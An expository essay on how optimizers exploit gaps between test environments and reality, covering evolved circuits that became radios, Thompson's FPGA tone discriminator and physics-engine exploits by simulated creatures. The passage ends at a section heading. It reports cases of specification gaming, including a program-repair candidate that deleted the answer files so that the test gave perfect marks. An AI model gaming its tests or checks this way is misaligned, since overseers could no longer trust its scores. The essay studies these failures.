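# Exploits outside the tester's model of the environment

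## What a test environment leaves out

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that a computer program designed by trial and error on a real circuit board to produce a steady oscillation. Some of them scored well by amplifying stable radio signals from PCs in the same laboratory instead of oscillating steadily themselves.

If the program had run in a circuit simulator instead, no circuit could have scored in this way, because the simulator would have contained transistors and switches but no PCs. Testers have to ask what a result inside a model can establish about a system that will later run in a world that contains more than the model does. This question comes up for chips, robots trained in simulation, AI agents whose work a program grades, and devices with a mathematical proof of security.

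### The parts of a test

An optimizer is any process that searches for options that score high on an objective, which is the rule for scoring what an option does. An option may be a circuit, a robot's body, a computer program or a plan of action. An optimizer doesn't have to understand anything, since a process that varies options blindly and keeps those that score higher also qualifies.

Evolutionary algorithms are the clearest example. Such an algorithm starts with random candidates, such as controllers for a legged robot, and scores each one, perhaps by how far the robot walks before it falls. It copies the best scorers with small random changes, discards most of the others, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020), a collection of anecdotes from the field, compares this to horse breeding. The scoring rule, or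 "fitness function", takes the place of the breeder's judgment.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning rule adjusts the agent so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. This changes one agent over many trials, whereas an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly replaces members of a population. Both methods keep whatever raises the score, regardless of how.

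Many of these searches run in a simulator, a program that computes what would happen to a candidate, and they do so mainly to save time. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment that took 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving on a small real robot, with 100 generations at 39 minutes each. At that pace, a million generations would take about 74 years. Real robots also break, run out of power, and have to return to their starting positions between trials.

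A modeled environment can be a simulator, the formal model behind a proof, or the unwritten assumptions that someone brings to a workbench, such as the assumption that a circuit's only inputs are the wires attached to it. Unwritten assumptions are easy to forget. Bird and Layzell tested on real hardware, so none of the physics was missing, but the PCs were not part of the intended set-up.

The test harness is the software and equipment that runs, measures and scores a candidate. For a program that repairs other programs, the harness might be test cases and text files with the correct answers. A channel is any causal route by which a system can affect its score or surroundings, or be affected by them. Examples include a wheel turning against the floor, warmth reaching a chip from the room, and a program's permission to write to a folder.

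### Two directions of mismatch

Jakobi points out that a simulation can model only a finite set of the real world's features, and even those inaccurately. To keep the simulated world coherent, the programmer fills the gaps with arbitrary values and processes, which Jakobi calls "implementation aspects". A controller can come to depend on these even though they correspond to nothing in reality, and it will then probably fail on the real robot.

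Write M for everything that can happen in the model and R for everything that can happen in reality. A simulator artifact is behavior in M but outside R, such as a collision routine that gives a body free energy. An omitted channel lies in R but outside M. (Plain inaccuracy, such as a friction value that is ten percent off, is a milder matter, and a controller with some tolerance will often survive it.)

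A search inside the simulator can exploit an artifact of the simulation and produce a design that scores highly in testing but does not work when someone builds it. This wastes effort, sometimes a lot, but people will discover the error before relying on the result if they try the design in reality or at least watch it run.

A simulator gives no warning of a channel it omits. No candidate can use that channel in simulation, so each candidate's score is the same whether or not the channel exists in the world. The scores are therefore no evidence about whether it exists, and a longer search in the same simulator does not help. The channel can cause trouble only once the system runs in reality. Even then, a fixed controller from the simulator would use it only by accident, because it was never selected for doing so. A system that keeps searching after it leaves the simulator, by learning or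 by planning, is more worrying.

Bird and Layzell think that even a careful programmer could not close the gaps. The experimenter has to specify how each stimulus changes the state of a sensor, and has to leave out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the computation tractable. These choices limit the possible interactions between a system and its surroundings. Bird and Layzell conclude that simulating the evolution of a truly new kind of sensor is impossible in practice, because the simulation can include only stimuli that somebody has already listed.

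Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) extend the point to deployed AI systems in *Specification gaming*. They attribute the problem to "a failure of abstraction", which designers can also make about real infrastructure, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. Their example is a traffic optimizer whose designers wrongly assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. Probably nobody wrote the assumption down, because the detail never occurred to anyone. The parallel seems right about the cause but is weaker on the consequences, because an agent exploits a simulator bug in front of its developers, while a hole in the real routing software stays hidden until the optimizer is at work on real roads.

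Whether a bug counts as an artifact also depends on what the model stands in for. Lehman and colleagues report that an evolutionary algorithm exploited a fault in the Atari game Q*bert to raise the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The fault is part of reality for somebody who wants high scores at Q*bert, but an artifact for somebody who uses the game as a proxy for skill at other tasks.

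### Why the published cases lean toward artifacts

Krakovna and colleagues also collect examples of systems that meet an objective as stated but miss its purpose. One copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. Roughly twenty involve a flaw in a simulator, a game or a learned model that the system exploited. Only three involve a physical effect the experimenters had not modeled: the evolved radio, a circuit that needed a logic gate not connected to the rest of it, and an image classifier that inferred the labels from hard-drive timing. The source for the classifier is a comment on an internet forum, so only the other two cases are firm.

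These numbers are a poor guide to how often each kind occurs. A search can exploit an omitted channel only if it has access to the physical system, and researchers tend to use simulators because they cost less. Simulator exploits are also easier to notice. A simulated body that shoots into the air for no reason looks wrong to anybody watching, and computer animator Karl Sims's web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, points to a video with a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers". A circuit that takes its signal from the air looks like any other circuit, and Bird and Layzell noticed theirs when they examined high scorers with an oscilloscope. They had difficulty working out how even the properly oscillating circuits worked, whereas the author of a simulator can at least read the faulty line of code.

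The record is also incomplete because surprises of this sort rarely reach journals. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons: scientists regard surprise as subjective, the incidents usually had little to do with the research question or got in its way, and articles by convention report the final successful experiment as if it had been the only one. Their own collection, which they describe as a "greatest hits", contains 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Such material is good evidence that both kinds of exploit happen, but very weak evidence of how often they do.

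### Wrong scores and changed conditions

Many of the best-known stories involve neither kind of mismatch. In 1994 Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. To get them to move over land, Sims scored each one by its average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snakelike motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

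Taller bodies scored higher because they moved farther when they fell. Suppose the score is the average sideways speed of the body's center over ten seconds. When a rigid pole of height *h* topples about its foot, its center moves sideways by *h*/2, which averages *h*/20 per second. A 20-meter pole would therefore score one meter per second without using any muscles.

A more accurate simulator would have changed nothing here, because a real pole would also fall and would score under the same rule. The fault was in the objective, which rewarded speed from any source when Sims wanted locomotion. The fix was to let each creature's initial potential energy run out before scoring its movement.

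Another researcher, Peter Krcah, had the same problem twice while evolving virtual creatures to jump, because the scores failed to exclude behavior that the physics allowed. Krcah first scored each creature by the highest point its center of gravity reached, which sometimes produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some creatures evolved into a long pole with a few large blocks on top. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which increased the recorded jump height nearly tenfold.

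Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so they treat a simulator exploit as a case of specification gaming. Lehman and colleagues separate misspecified fitness functions from exploited bugs, which is more useful for deciding what to repair. The objective is wrong if the behavior would earn the same score in reality and still be unwanted. When the behavior would stop working in reality, the fault is in the model of the environment.

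Ordinary distribution shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training or testing, is also a different problem. When Bird and Layzell swapped the transistors in one of their evolved oscillators for nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. That is a serious weakness in an oscillator, but no process had searched for transistors that would cause it.

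Search raises the chance of finding a rare effect. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 scores higher because of a stray channel. A tester who examines a single random candidate has a 0.01 percent chance of encountering the effect. An optimizer that tries 100,000 independent candidates has about a 99.995 percent chance of encountering it at least once, and it then keeps that candidate and breeds from it. An effect too rare to matter under random variation can therefore become the basis of the final design. A design that depends on a stray channel tends to fail when conditions change, and the failure may be the first sign of the channel.

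### Where the omissions lie

Most omissions from a test environment are sensible. Jakobi remarks that there is little point in modeling the color of objects for a robot that has only sonar. Problems come from omissions that looked equally safe but weren't, and these occur in at least four places.

| What the model omits | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Some evolved oscillators worked until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains; tiny disturbances in the supply voltage apparently mattered to them | Bird and Layzell |
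| Outputs | A candidate in an automatic program-repair experiment deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which the test gave perfect marks to it and its peers | Lehman and colleagues |
| Couplings between parts | On a chip that Adrian Thompson configured by evolution, performance fell when Thompson disabled elements with no connection to the main circuit | Lehman and colleagues |
| The measuring apparatus | Evolved circuits used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to ground, and stopped working when it was unplugged | Bird and Layzell |

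The deleted-files exploit required both a program that could delete its own answer key and a scoring rule that gave full marks when the answers were missing. Because of the scoring rule, it could also be classed as a wrong score, as Lehman and colleagues do. But a test designed as if the key were fixed doesn't account for the program's ability to delete it.

The oscilloscope case is the clearest of the four because a follow-up simulation confirmed the explanation. The simulated circuit worked when it included a resistance to represent the oscilloscope. Adding this one component was enough to model the channel, but the channel was discovered only through the physical circuit.

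## Circuits evolved on physical hardware

Engineers who evolve electronic circuits can score the candidates in a simulator or on a real chip, which is called intrinsic evolution. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) compares the two methods. A simulated circuit is easy to analyze because the software can display the voltage at any point, but modeling even a small part of semiconductor physics takes so much computing that the search becomes very slow. A real chip can be quicker and needs no model, but test equipment can't reach most of its insides, and a candidate can gain from any physical effect that happens to improve its output.

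*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, presented it at a conference in 1996, and the proceedings were published in 1997. He wanted the search to use the physical behavior of the silicon freely, instead of treating the chip as a fast way to run a designer's idealized model. The purpose of the experiment was therefore to use unmodeled physics, but nobody could predict which physics the winning circuit would use.

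### The tone discriminator

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry a computer can rearrange by writing new settings into the chip's memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, has 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid, and each cell connects to its four neighbors. A cell can combine its neighbors' signals in a simple logic function, such as AND, and can pass a signal straight across. Thompson gave the search a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one fixed input and one fixed output. Eighteen bits set each cell's function and connections, so a string of 1,800 bits, the "genotype", describes a whole circuit. No setting can damage the chip, so the program could safely try any string it produced.

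The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. With a clock, a circuit could do this easily by counting the ticks in each cycle, since the slower tone would give ten times as many. Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, about 200,000 times as long. Thompson writes that many people thought the task impossible.

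He started with 50 random strings. After testing all 50 on the chip, the program copied the best one unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, usually by splicing two strings together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

Each test lasted five seconds. The circuit received ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, while an analog integrator added up the voltage at the output pin during each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was:

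fitness = | *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scored higher the more its average output voltage differed between the tones, regardless of which tone gave the higher voltage.

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ correct a flaw in the test harness. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output should score zero, since its average voltage is the same for both tones. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and when both constants were 1, the search got permanently stuck on circuits that copied their input. Thompson fixed this by calibrating the constants to values that differ by only about 0.7 percent, which shows that even a small measurement error can trap a search.

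An earlier scoring rule had failed for another reason. It registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, so it gave no credit for small improvements. With the integrator, the best circuit improved in steps that Thompson photographed on an oscilloscope:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A constant 5 volts, whatever the tone |
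| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

Another 1,000 generations brought no visible change, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. With 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per test, 5,000 generations require about two weeks of testing, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

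### Cells with no wired path to the output

Thompson writes that the waveforms from the middle of the run would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. A logic gate is really a few transistors that together act as a strong amplifier. Digital designers follow rules which ensure that each gate's output has settled at fully high or fully low before another part of the circuit uses it. These rules let them describe the chip as handling only 0s and 1s. Thompson imposed none of them, so from the first generation the search could use the in-between voltages and exact gate delays that the digital description leaves out.

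To find which parts of the final circuit mattered, Thompson first traced every route by which a cell could affect the output, which eliminated about half the circuit. A program then picked cells at random, clamped each one's output to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. It released the cell if the score fell and otherwise left it clamped. These tests had to be longer than those in the evolutionary run. Even so, some cells in the top-left corner each had too small an effect to register, although clamping all of them together noticeably hurt performance. Thompson checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

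A working core of 32 cells remained. Some of these cells had no wired path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse, so they must have affected their neighbors in some other way. Thompson suggested the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not confirm either explanation.

Later work partly explained how the circuit worked. Bird and Layzell summarize the finding as a timing mechanism in which a subtle analog property of the chip, "possibly parasitic capacitance", changed the circuit's internal delays according to the input frequency. (Parasitic capacitance is the small, unintended capacity of wires and transistors to store charge.) A digital simulation never reproduced the circuit's behavior, even with many different delays and capacitances, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. So the mechanism depended on a property of that kind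 of silicon device that the logic diagram didn't include.

Popular accounts of this story are more dramatic than Thompson's own. In *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a *New Scientist* article based on interviews, Davidson (1997) reports that 32 cells were essential, that "a further five" had no route to the output, and that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected those five. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives a total of 37 cells and says that disabling any one of the five destroys the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart.

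Thompson gives 32 as the size of the whole working circuit, which on the natural reading already includes the gray cells. Clamping one of the gray cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, either a few unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. One gray cell, at the bottom right, mattered a great deal. Two active connections ran through that cell, so it was not physically isolated from the circuit, but the output that Thompson clamped led nowhere. Damn Interesting also names magnetic fields as the most likely mechanism, which goes further than Thompson did. Even with these corrections, the result is surprising, because according to the logic diagram a cell with no wired path should have no effect at all.

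### Heat and a different patch of silicon

The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the speed of its components, which changes with temperature. During the run, the chip's case stayed within about five degrees of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that 10-degree range. In the middle of that range it had a good margin for error, with a steady low output for inputs below 1.6 kHz and a steady high output for inputs above 4.5 kHz.

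Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. When hot, the circuit's output dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time during the 10 kHz tone. When cold, the circuit made the opposite mistake during the 1 kHz tone. Thompson thought no one could reasonably expect more of it, because the search had never tested a circuit outside the 10-degree range.

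In the 1996 experiment, Thompson loaded the final population into another 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old region lost about 7 percent of its score, but another came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations there, performance was perfect again. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit lost some of its score and another one worked perfectly. Damn Interesting reports that the final program did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. The circuit did perform worse on a second chip, but this was in later tests.

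The circuit therefore depended on its particular silicon, but only weakly, and the dependence was easy to repair with access to the new hardware, by picking another circuit or running the search again there. Somebody who had only copied the best design to the new region would have had a slightly faulty circuit and, without testing it, no way of knowing. In response, Thompson planned to evolve circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures. *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) describes circuits that were under selection to work in several areas of one chip.

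### Replications and relatives on other chips

Other researchers found similar dependence in a search, also on real FPGAs, for circuits that switch an output on and off at a chosen frequency. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that the evolved circuits' frequencies depended on temperature and on the individual piece of silicon. The circuits also passed the test by running at a multiple of the target frequency, which the test harness's sampling equipment recorded as the target frequency. This is aliasing, the effect that can make a fast-spinning wheel look slow on film. A 9 kHz signal sampled 10,000 times a second, for example, gives the same pattern of readings as a 1 kHz signal.

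Thompson's line of research then stalled. According to Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, a major reason was that Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, which included his chip. Researchers also need to know what each bit of the configuration file does, but manufacturers stopped publishing this information and began encrypting the files. Experiments became possible again after outsiders worked out the file format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip.

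Whitley and colleagues first checked whether supposedly identical chips of this type differ. They designed an oscillator by hand, with every cell passing a signal on to the next, and loaded it onto four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across the chips, a spread of about 6 percent. This wouldn't affect an ordinary digital design, since its clock allows for such variation, but nothing in a search for an unclocked circuit on a single chip favors circuits that tolerate it.

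They then evolved a circuit to give a set number of pulses per second, using a population of 50 over 100 generations, and moved the best result to three other chips. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the circuit recovered when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until the chip warmed up.

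These failures are much worse than the 7 percent that Thompson measured, but the comparison is loose because Thompson moved a circuit within one chip, while this experiment used a different task and different hardware. It also tested only one circuit, which worked poorly even where it had evolved. The circuit's pulses came at irregular intervals, and the measured frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz. The harness counted pulses over one second and compared the total with the target, so unevenly spaced pulses could score as well as evenly spaced ones. Whitley and colleagues list this one-second test among the possible causes of the instability.

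*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports successfully repeating Thompson's tone discriminator experiment on an iCE40, using a method that allows over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than previous approaches. Evolving an unclocked circuit for this task is therefore possible on more than one obsolete chip. The influence of the gray cells has less support, since the evidence for it comes from the analysis of Thompson's original circuit.

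### The oscillators that became radios

Paul Layzell built the Evolvable Motherboard partly because the inside of an FPGA is hard to inspect. Its electronic switches can connect plug-in components in any combination, and a computer can set up a new circuit on it in less than a millisecond. Layzell used it to evolve oscillators that run at a precise frequency without capacitors. Designers normally set the frequency by letting a capacitor discharge through a resistor, but low frequencies need large capacitors, which are difficult to fit on a chip.

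The search had ten transistors to work with and a target of 25 kHz. In preliminary runs Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an actual oscillation. This failed, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the search had nothing to build on. So he also rewarded the strength of any output signal, even if it was only noise. Bird and Layzell give the resulting rule:

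fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|) if *f* is above 60 Hz

fitness = *a* otherwise

Here *a* is the average amplitude of the output and *f* its average frequency, over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are *f*min and *f*max, so *f*min/*f*max is 1 for a steady signal and close to 0 for an erratic one. The constant *k* is the scale factor of the device that converted frequency into voltage for measurement. Layzell had set it so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts, which makes *k* 0.12 volts per kilohertz. The converter also prevented aliasing, the fault that had shaped the oscillators of 1999.

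Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. The circuits that amplified radio signals from the PCs also scored well, although their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency changed rapidly.

A made-up example shows how the formula allowed this. Suppose a circuit picks up a 20 kHz signal and amplifies it to 30 millivolts (0.03 volts). If the frequency holds steady during the test, the circuit scores 0.03 + 0.12 × 20 = 2.43. A true oscillator at exactly 25 kHz and 100 millivolts scores 3.1. A circuit that puts out equally strong noise, with the same average frequency but a lowest reading one tenth of the highest, scores only 0.27. Amplitude adds little to the radio's score. The reward for amplitude matters earlier in the search because it favors amplifiers, and an amplifier that happens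 to pick up a steady signal also earns most of the points for frequency.

Twenty samples at 100-microsecond intervals cover two milliseconds. The radio signals were stable enough over that time to pass as steady, although they fluctuated over longer periods. A longer test would probably have excluded these circuits, but it would still have let through a circuit that received a steadier signal, because the formula does not distinguish a frequency the circuit generates from one it receives.

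Layzell put the 60 Hz cutoff in the formula to stop circuits from earning points for mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain. He had not thought of the PCs as another external source of stray signals, so he did not exclude their signals.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, since a heavier load would weaken the already faint signal. The evolved circuits used the copper tracks of the printed circuit board as the aerial. These led to a programmable switch that was open (off), with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In a circuit diagram, neither the board nor an open switch would have any function. The arrangement was so sensitive that when a person brought a hand close to one of the non-oscillating circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed up until the person moved away or touched something earthed.

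Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes "one circuit" that became a radio, whereas Bird and Layzell write of "some". They introduce their explanation a little cautiously, with "it seems". They traced the aerial and the high-resistance input but don't describe the obvious check of switching the PCs off. Their explanation still fits everything they saw, and no other explanation stands out.

### What else on the bench became part of a circuit

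One evolved oscillator stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron. It seemed to depend on the iron, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and heavily filtered mains. But when the experimenters loaded the same circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off.

Further tests showed that the circuit failed if the computer set the programmable switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell infer that the circuit depended on some starting condition, such as a trapped charge, that arose only when the switches closed in a particular sequence. The iron had probably just jolted the circuit out of a state that it couldn't return to by itself. Circuit diagrams don't show the order in which a computer loads a design, and few engineers would consider it part of the design.

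Jason Lohn, who led a group at NASA that evolved antennas and circuits, told Salon that researchers sometimes power a circuit through a faulty wire by mistake, and that when they repair the wire, many of the most promising circuits stop working. The anecdote lacks details, but it fits the pattern. The population had adapted to a power supply that always included the fault.

Layzell simulated the proper oscillators with all the parasitic capacitance he expected the physical circuit to have, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The programmable switches almost certainly played an important role, since they are semiconductor devices with a little capacitance and inductance of their own, but the experimenters could probe only their outer connections. Adding one resistor had made the simulation match reality for the circuits that used the oscilloscope, but nobody found what was missing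 or badly wrong in the model of the proper oscillators.

Layzell had given a general reason to expect this. Standard circuit simulators such as SPICE are designed to check conventional designs, so they model transistors less accurately in unconventional arrangements. Evolved circuits often use components in ways that no designer would. A circuit evolved on hardware can therefore fail in the simulator, just as a circuit that relies on a simulator artifact fails on hardware.

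### Why a simulator could not have produced the radio

Bird and Layzell use the mammalian ear as a biological example of a new sensor. A bone that supported the gills of early fish later propped up the jaw, then began to transmit vibrations, and finally became part of the middle ear. Nobody defined hearing as a goal or the bone as a component for it. They argue that a simulation could not in practice reproduce a process like this, because the programmer's choice of stimuli fixes the possible interactions before the search begins. The search can select and combine those interactions, but it can't add new ones.

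Some researchers had tried to loosen the constraint by letting the search vary the number of sensors or the size of the controller that turns sensor readings into behavior. Others proposed dropping the explicit scoring rule and letting creatures survive on their energy reserves, as animals do. Bird and Layzell reply that these changes don't address the problem, because they affect how the search moves through the listed possibilities but not which possibilities are listed.

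They also consider the objection that a sensor could be new to the creature even if the programmer had provided for it. A simulated animal that starts out blind and evolves to use light has gained an ability it did not have. They answer that building a new sensor differs from picking a stimulus off a finite list. They cite the biologist Richard Lewontin's observation that one can divide the world into ecological niches in infinitely many ways, and that only the presence of an organism shows which divisions are real niches. Similarly, they argue, a disturbance in the environment becomes a stimulus only when some device makes use of it.

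This answer depends partly on a definition, and someone who cares only about the animal's new ability may not accept it. The practical point is stronger and doesn't depend on that definition. Layzell's board could pick up radio waves because they were present in the room, whether or not anyone had listed them.

A programmer doesn't have to list stimuli one at a time. A simulator that solved the equations of electromagnetism for the whole board would let a copper track act as an aerial, even if the programmer had never thought of aerials. But the circuits would still have had nothing to receive unless somebody had also simulated the PCs in the room and the signals they give off. The simulation would also take an enormous amount of computation. Thompson notes that designing his circuit on paper would have meant tracking the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, which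 is why human designers restrict themselves to arrangements they can analyze. So the word "practically" in Bird and Layzell's conclusion is important. They have shown that a simulation will leave channels out if it has limited computing power and a programmer with ordinary foresight. That is enough for most purposes, but it doesn't prove that every simulation must leave channels out.

Simulated searches can still produce surprises. Layzell describes an earlier experiment in which Thompson evolved a slow oscillator in a simulation of 100 very fast logic gates. The resulting circuit ran at 4 kHz, with a period about 100,000 times longer than the delay of a single gate. It combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, which drifted in and out of step and so produced a slow beat. Nobody had programmed the search to use beats, but the beat followed from the gates and delays in the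 simulator, whereas the radio depended on something that a simulation would have left out.

### Three conditions and a chemical ear

Bird and Layzell use the radio to derive three conditions that a device must meet before selection can shape it into a new kind of sensor. The device must exist in the physical world, its basic parts must have no fixed roles, and those parts must respond to a wide range of physical influences. Layzell's board met the second condition because he had let the components operate outside their normal ranges, so a track could serve as an aerial and a switch as a resistor. A conventional digital chip also exists in the physical world, but its design rules suppress most of the effects that a search could use.

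They know of only one earlier device that met all three. The British researcher Gordon Pask built it in the 1950s as part of his work in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Bird and Di Paolo (2008) give the fullest account of the device in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*.

Pask put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulfate solution and passed a current through them. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so it drew more current and grew further. The total current was limited, so this left less for the other threads, and those that carried none dissolved back into the solution. The threads could also repair themselves. When Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer cut a piece out of a thread and turned on the current, the gap moved along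 the thread from one electrode to the other and disappeared.

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and Beer tried to make the dish respond to sound. They measured the electrical response at one or more of the electrodes and increased the current supply when they got the response they wanted. More current only caused more growth, and nothing in the set-up specified what form that growth should take. Beer recalled hanging a microphone out of a window to catch the dawn traffic on Baker Street while Pask watched the cell and said, "It's growing an ear." In further experiments, which Pask described in 1959, a network came to respond to a 50 Hz tone and then to distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and Layzell put the training time at about half a day. Pask also reported networks that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

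The evidence for all this is thin. Beer published the story of that night in 2001, more than 40 years later, and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the system. Bird and Di Paolo write that they lack clear information about the experimental details and know of no independent replication. Jon Bird co-wrote both papers that present the ear as a forerunner of the radio, so they count as one opinion about its importance. The chemistry makes some sensitivity to vibration plausible, but the case from Layzell's circuits does not depend on the ear.

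The two devices also differ in a way that Bird and Layzell do not discuss. Pask and Beer chose sound in advance and rewarded the dish for responding to it, leaving only the mechanism open. Layzell chose no stimulus. He wanted an oscillator that needed no outside signal, but some of his circuits came to depend on one.

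## Simulated creatures and errors in simulated physics

Paul Layzell's circuits could pick up a radio signal because the signal was in the room. Simulated creatures, by contrast, can use only what their program computes. But the program gets some things wrong, and a search for high scores will often find the errors that raise the score.

### False energy from time steps

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates how bodies move. It approximates continuous motion in short time steps. At each step, it adds up the forces on every body, calculates the accelerations, and updates the velocities and positions. It also detects overlapping bodies and pushes them apart. Both updating the motion and separating the bodies can add energy that no muscle or motor supplied.

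The simplest way to update the motion is the explicit Euler method, which treats a body's velocity and acceleration at the start of a step as constant until the end of it. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, with velocity *v* and position *x* measured from its resting point. The spring gives it an acceleration of −*w*²*x*, where *w* is the angular frequency, a measure of how fast the weight oscillates. (At *w* = 10 per second, it completes about 1.6 cycles a second.) After a step of length *h*, the Euler method gives:

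new *x* = *x* + *hv*

new *v* = *v* − *hw*²*x*

The energy per unit of mass is (*v*² + *w*²*x*²)/2, and for a real frictionless spring it never changes. To see what happens in the simulator, put the new values into this formula. The terms containing *xv* cancel, which leaves:

new energy = old energy × (1 + *w*²*h*²)

The factor is greater than 1 no matter how short the step is, so the weight gains energy at every step. The table gives its energy after one simulated second as a multiple of its starting energy.

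| Step length *h* | Slow weight (*w* = 1) | Fast weight (*w* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 s | 1.005 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 s | 1.01 | 2.70 |
| 0.05 s | 1.05 | 87 |

With a step of 0.01 seconds, the slow weight gains about 1 percent in a second, which few people would notice, but the fast one gains about 170 percent in the same time. Shorter steps reduce the error, but halving the step doubles the computation.

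Karl Sims used the Euler method in the first simulator for his swimming creatures. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked well for typical motion, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the false energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The exact factor for a frictionless spring doesn't apply to a creature's joints, but fast motion gains false energy for the same reason. By 1994 Sims was using a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step size.

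The problem persisted with better engines. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system around a commercial physics engine in 1999 and early 2000, usually with a step of 0.05 seconds, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. They limited the forces on the joints, but some creatures still moved too violently for the engine to handle at that step length. Numerical errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the test when there were too many, or when high speeds showed that the creature had already "exploded". Since their score rewarded movement, a creature that blew apart might otherwise have scored well. They tried other engines too, and concluded that an evolutionary search would "almost inevitably" run into the weak points of any of them.

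### Bodies that overlap

A falling body can be above the ground at one step and partly below it at the next, because the engine computes nothing between steps. One common response is to push the body out with a force like a compressed spring's. A body falling at one meter per second can sink up to 1 centimeter before the engine applies this force if the step is 0.01 seconds, and up to 10 centimeters if the step is 0.1 seconds. The energy in a compressed spring grows with the square of the compression, so the longer step can release up to 100 times as much energy. The simulated body reaches that depth without any resistance, whereas a real body would lose speed as it compressed the spring.

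Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a physics simulator. To save computing time, the simulator chose a time step for each robot, with shorter steps for robots with more cells because these were assumed to be less stable. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the physics engine pushed them out again, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the floor. To prevent this, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the rule for setting the time step.

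The robot's body determined how accurately the simulator tested it. Developers can look for this kind of weakness before a search finds it. If any setting of the test harness depends on the candidate, the search can change the test by changing the candidate.

Other collision exploits come from programming mistakes. Some of Sims's jumping creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a particular way, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. In the video game NERO, where robots evolve while people play, the robots developed a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game's engine.

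### Numbers and formulas outside their range

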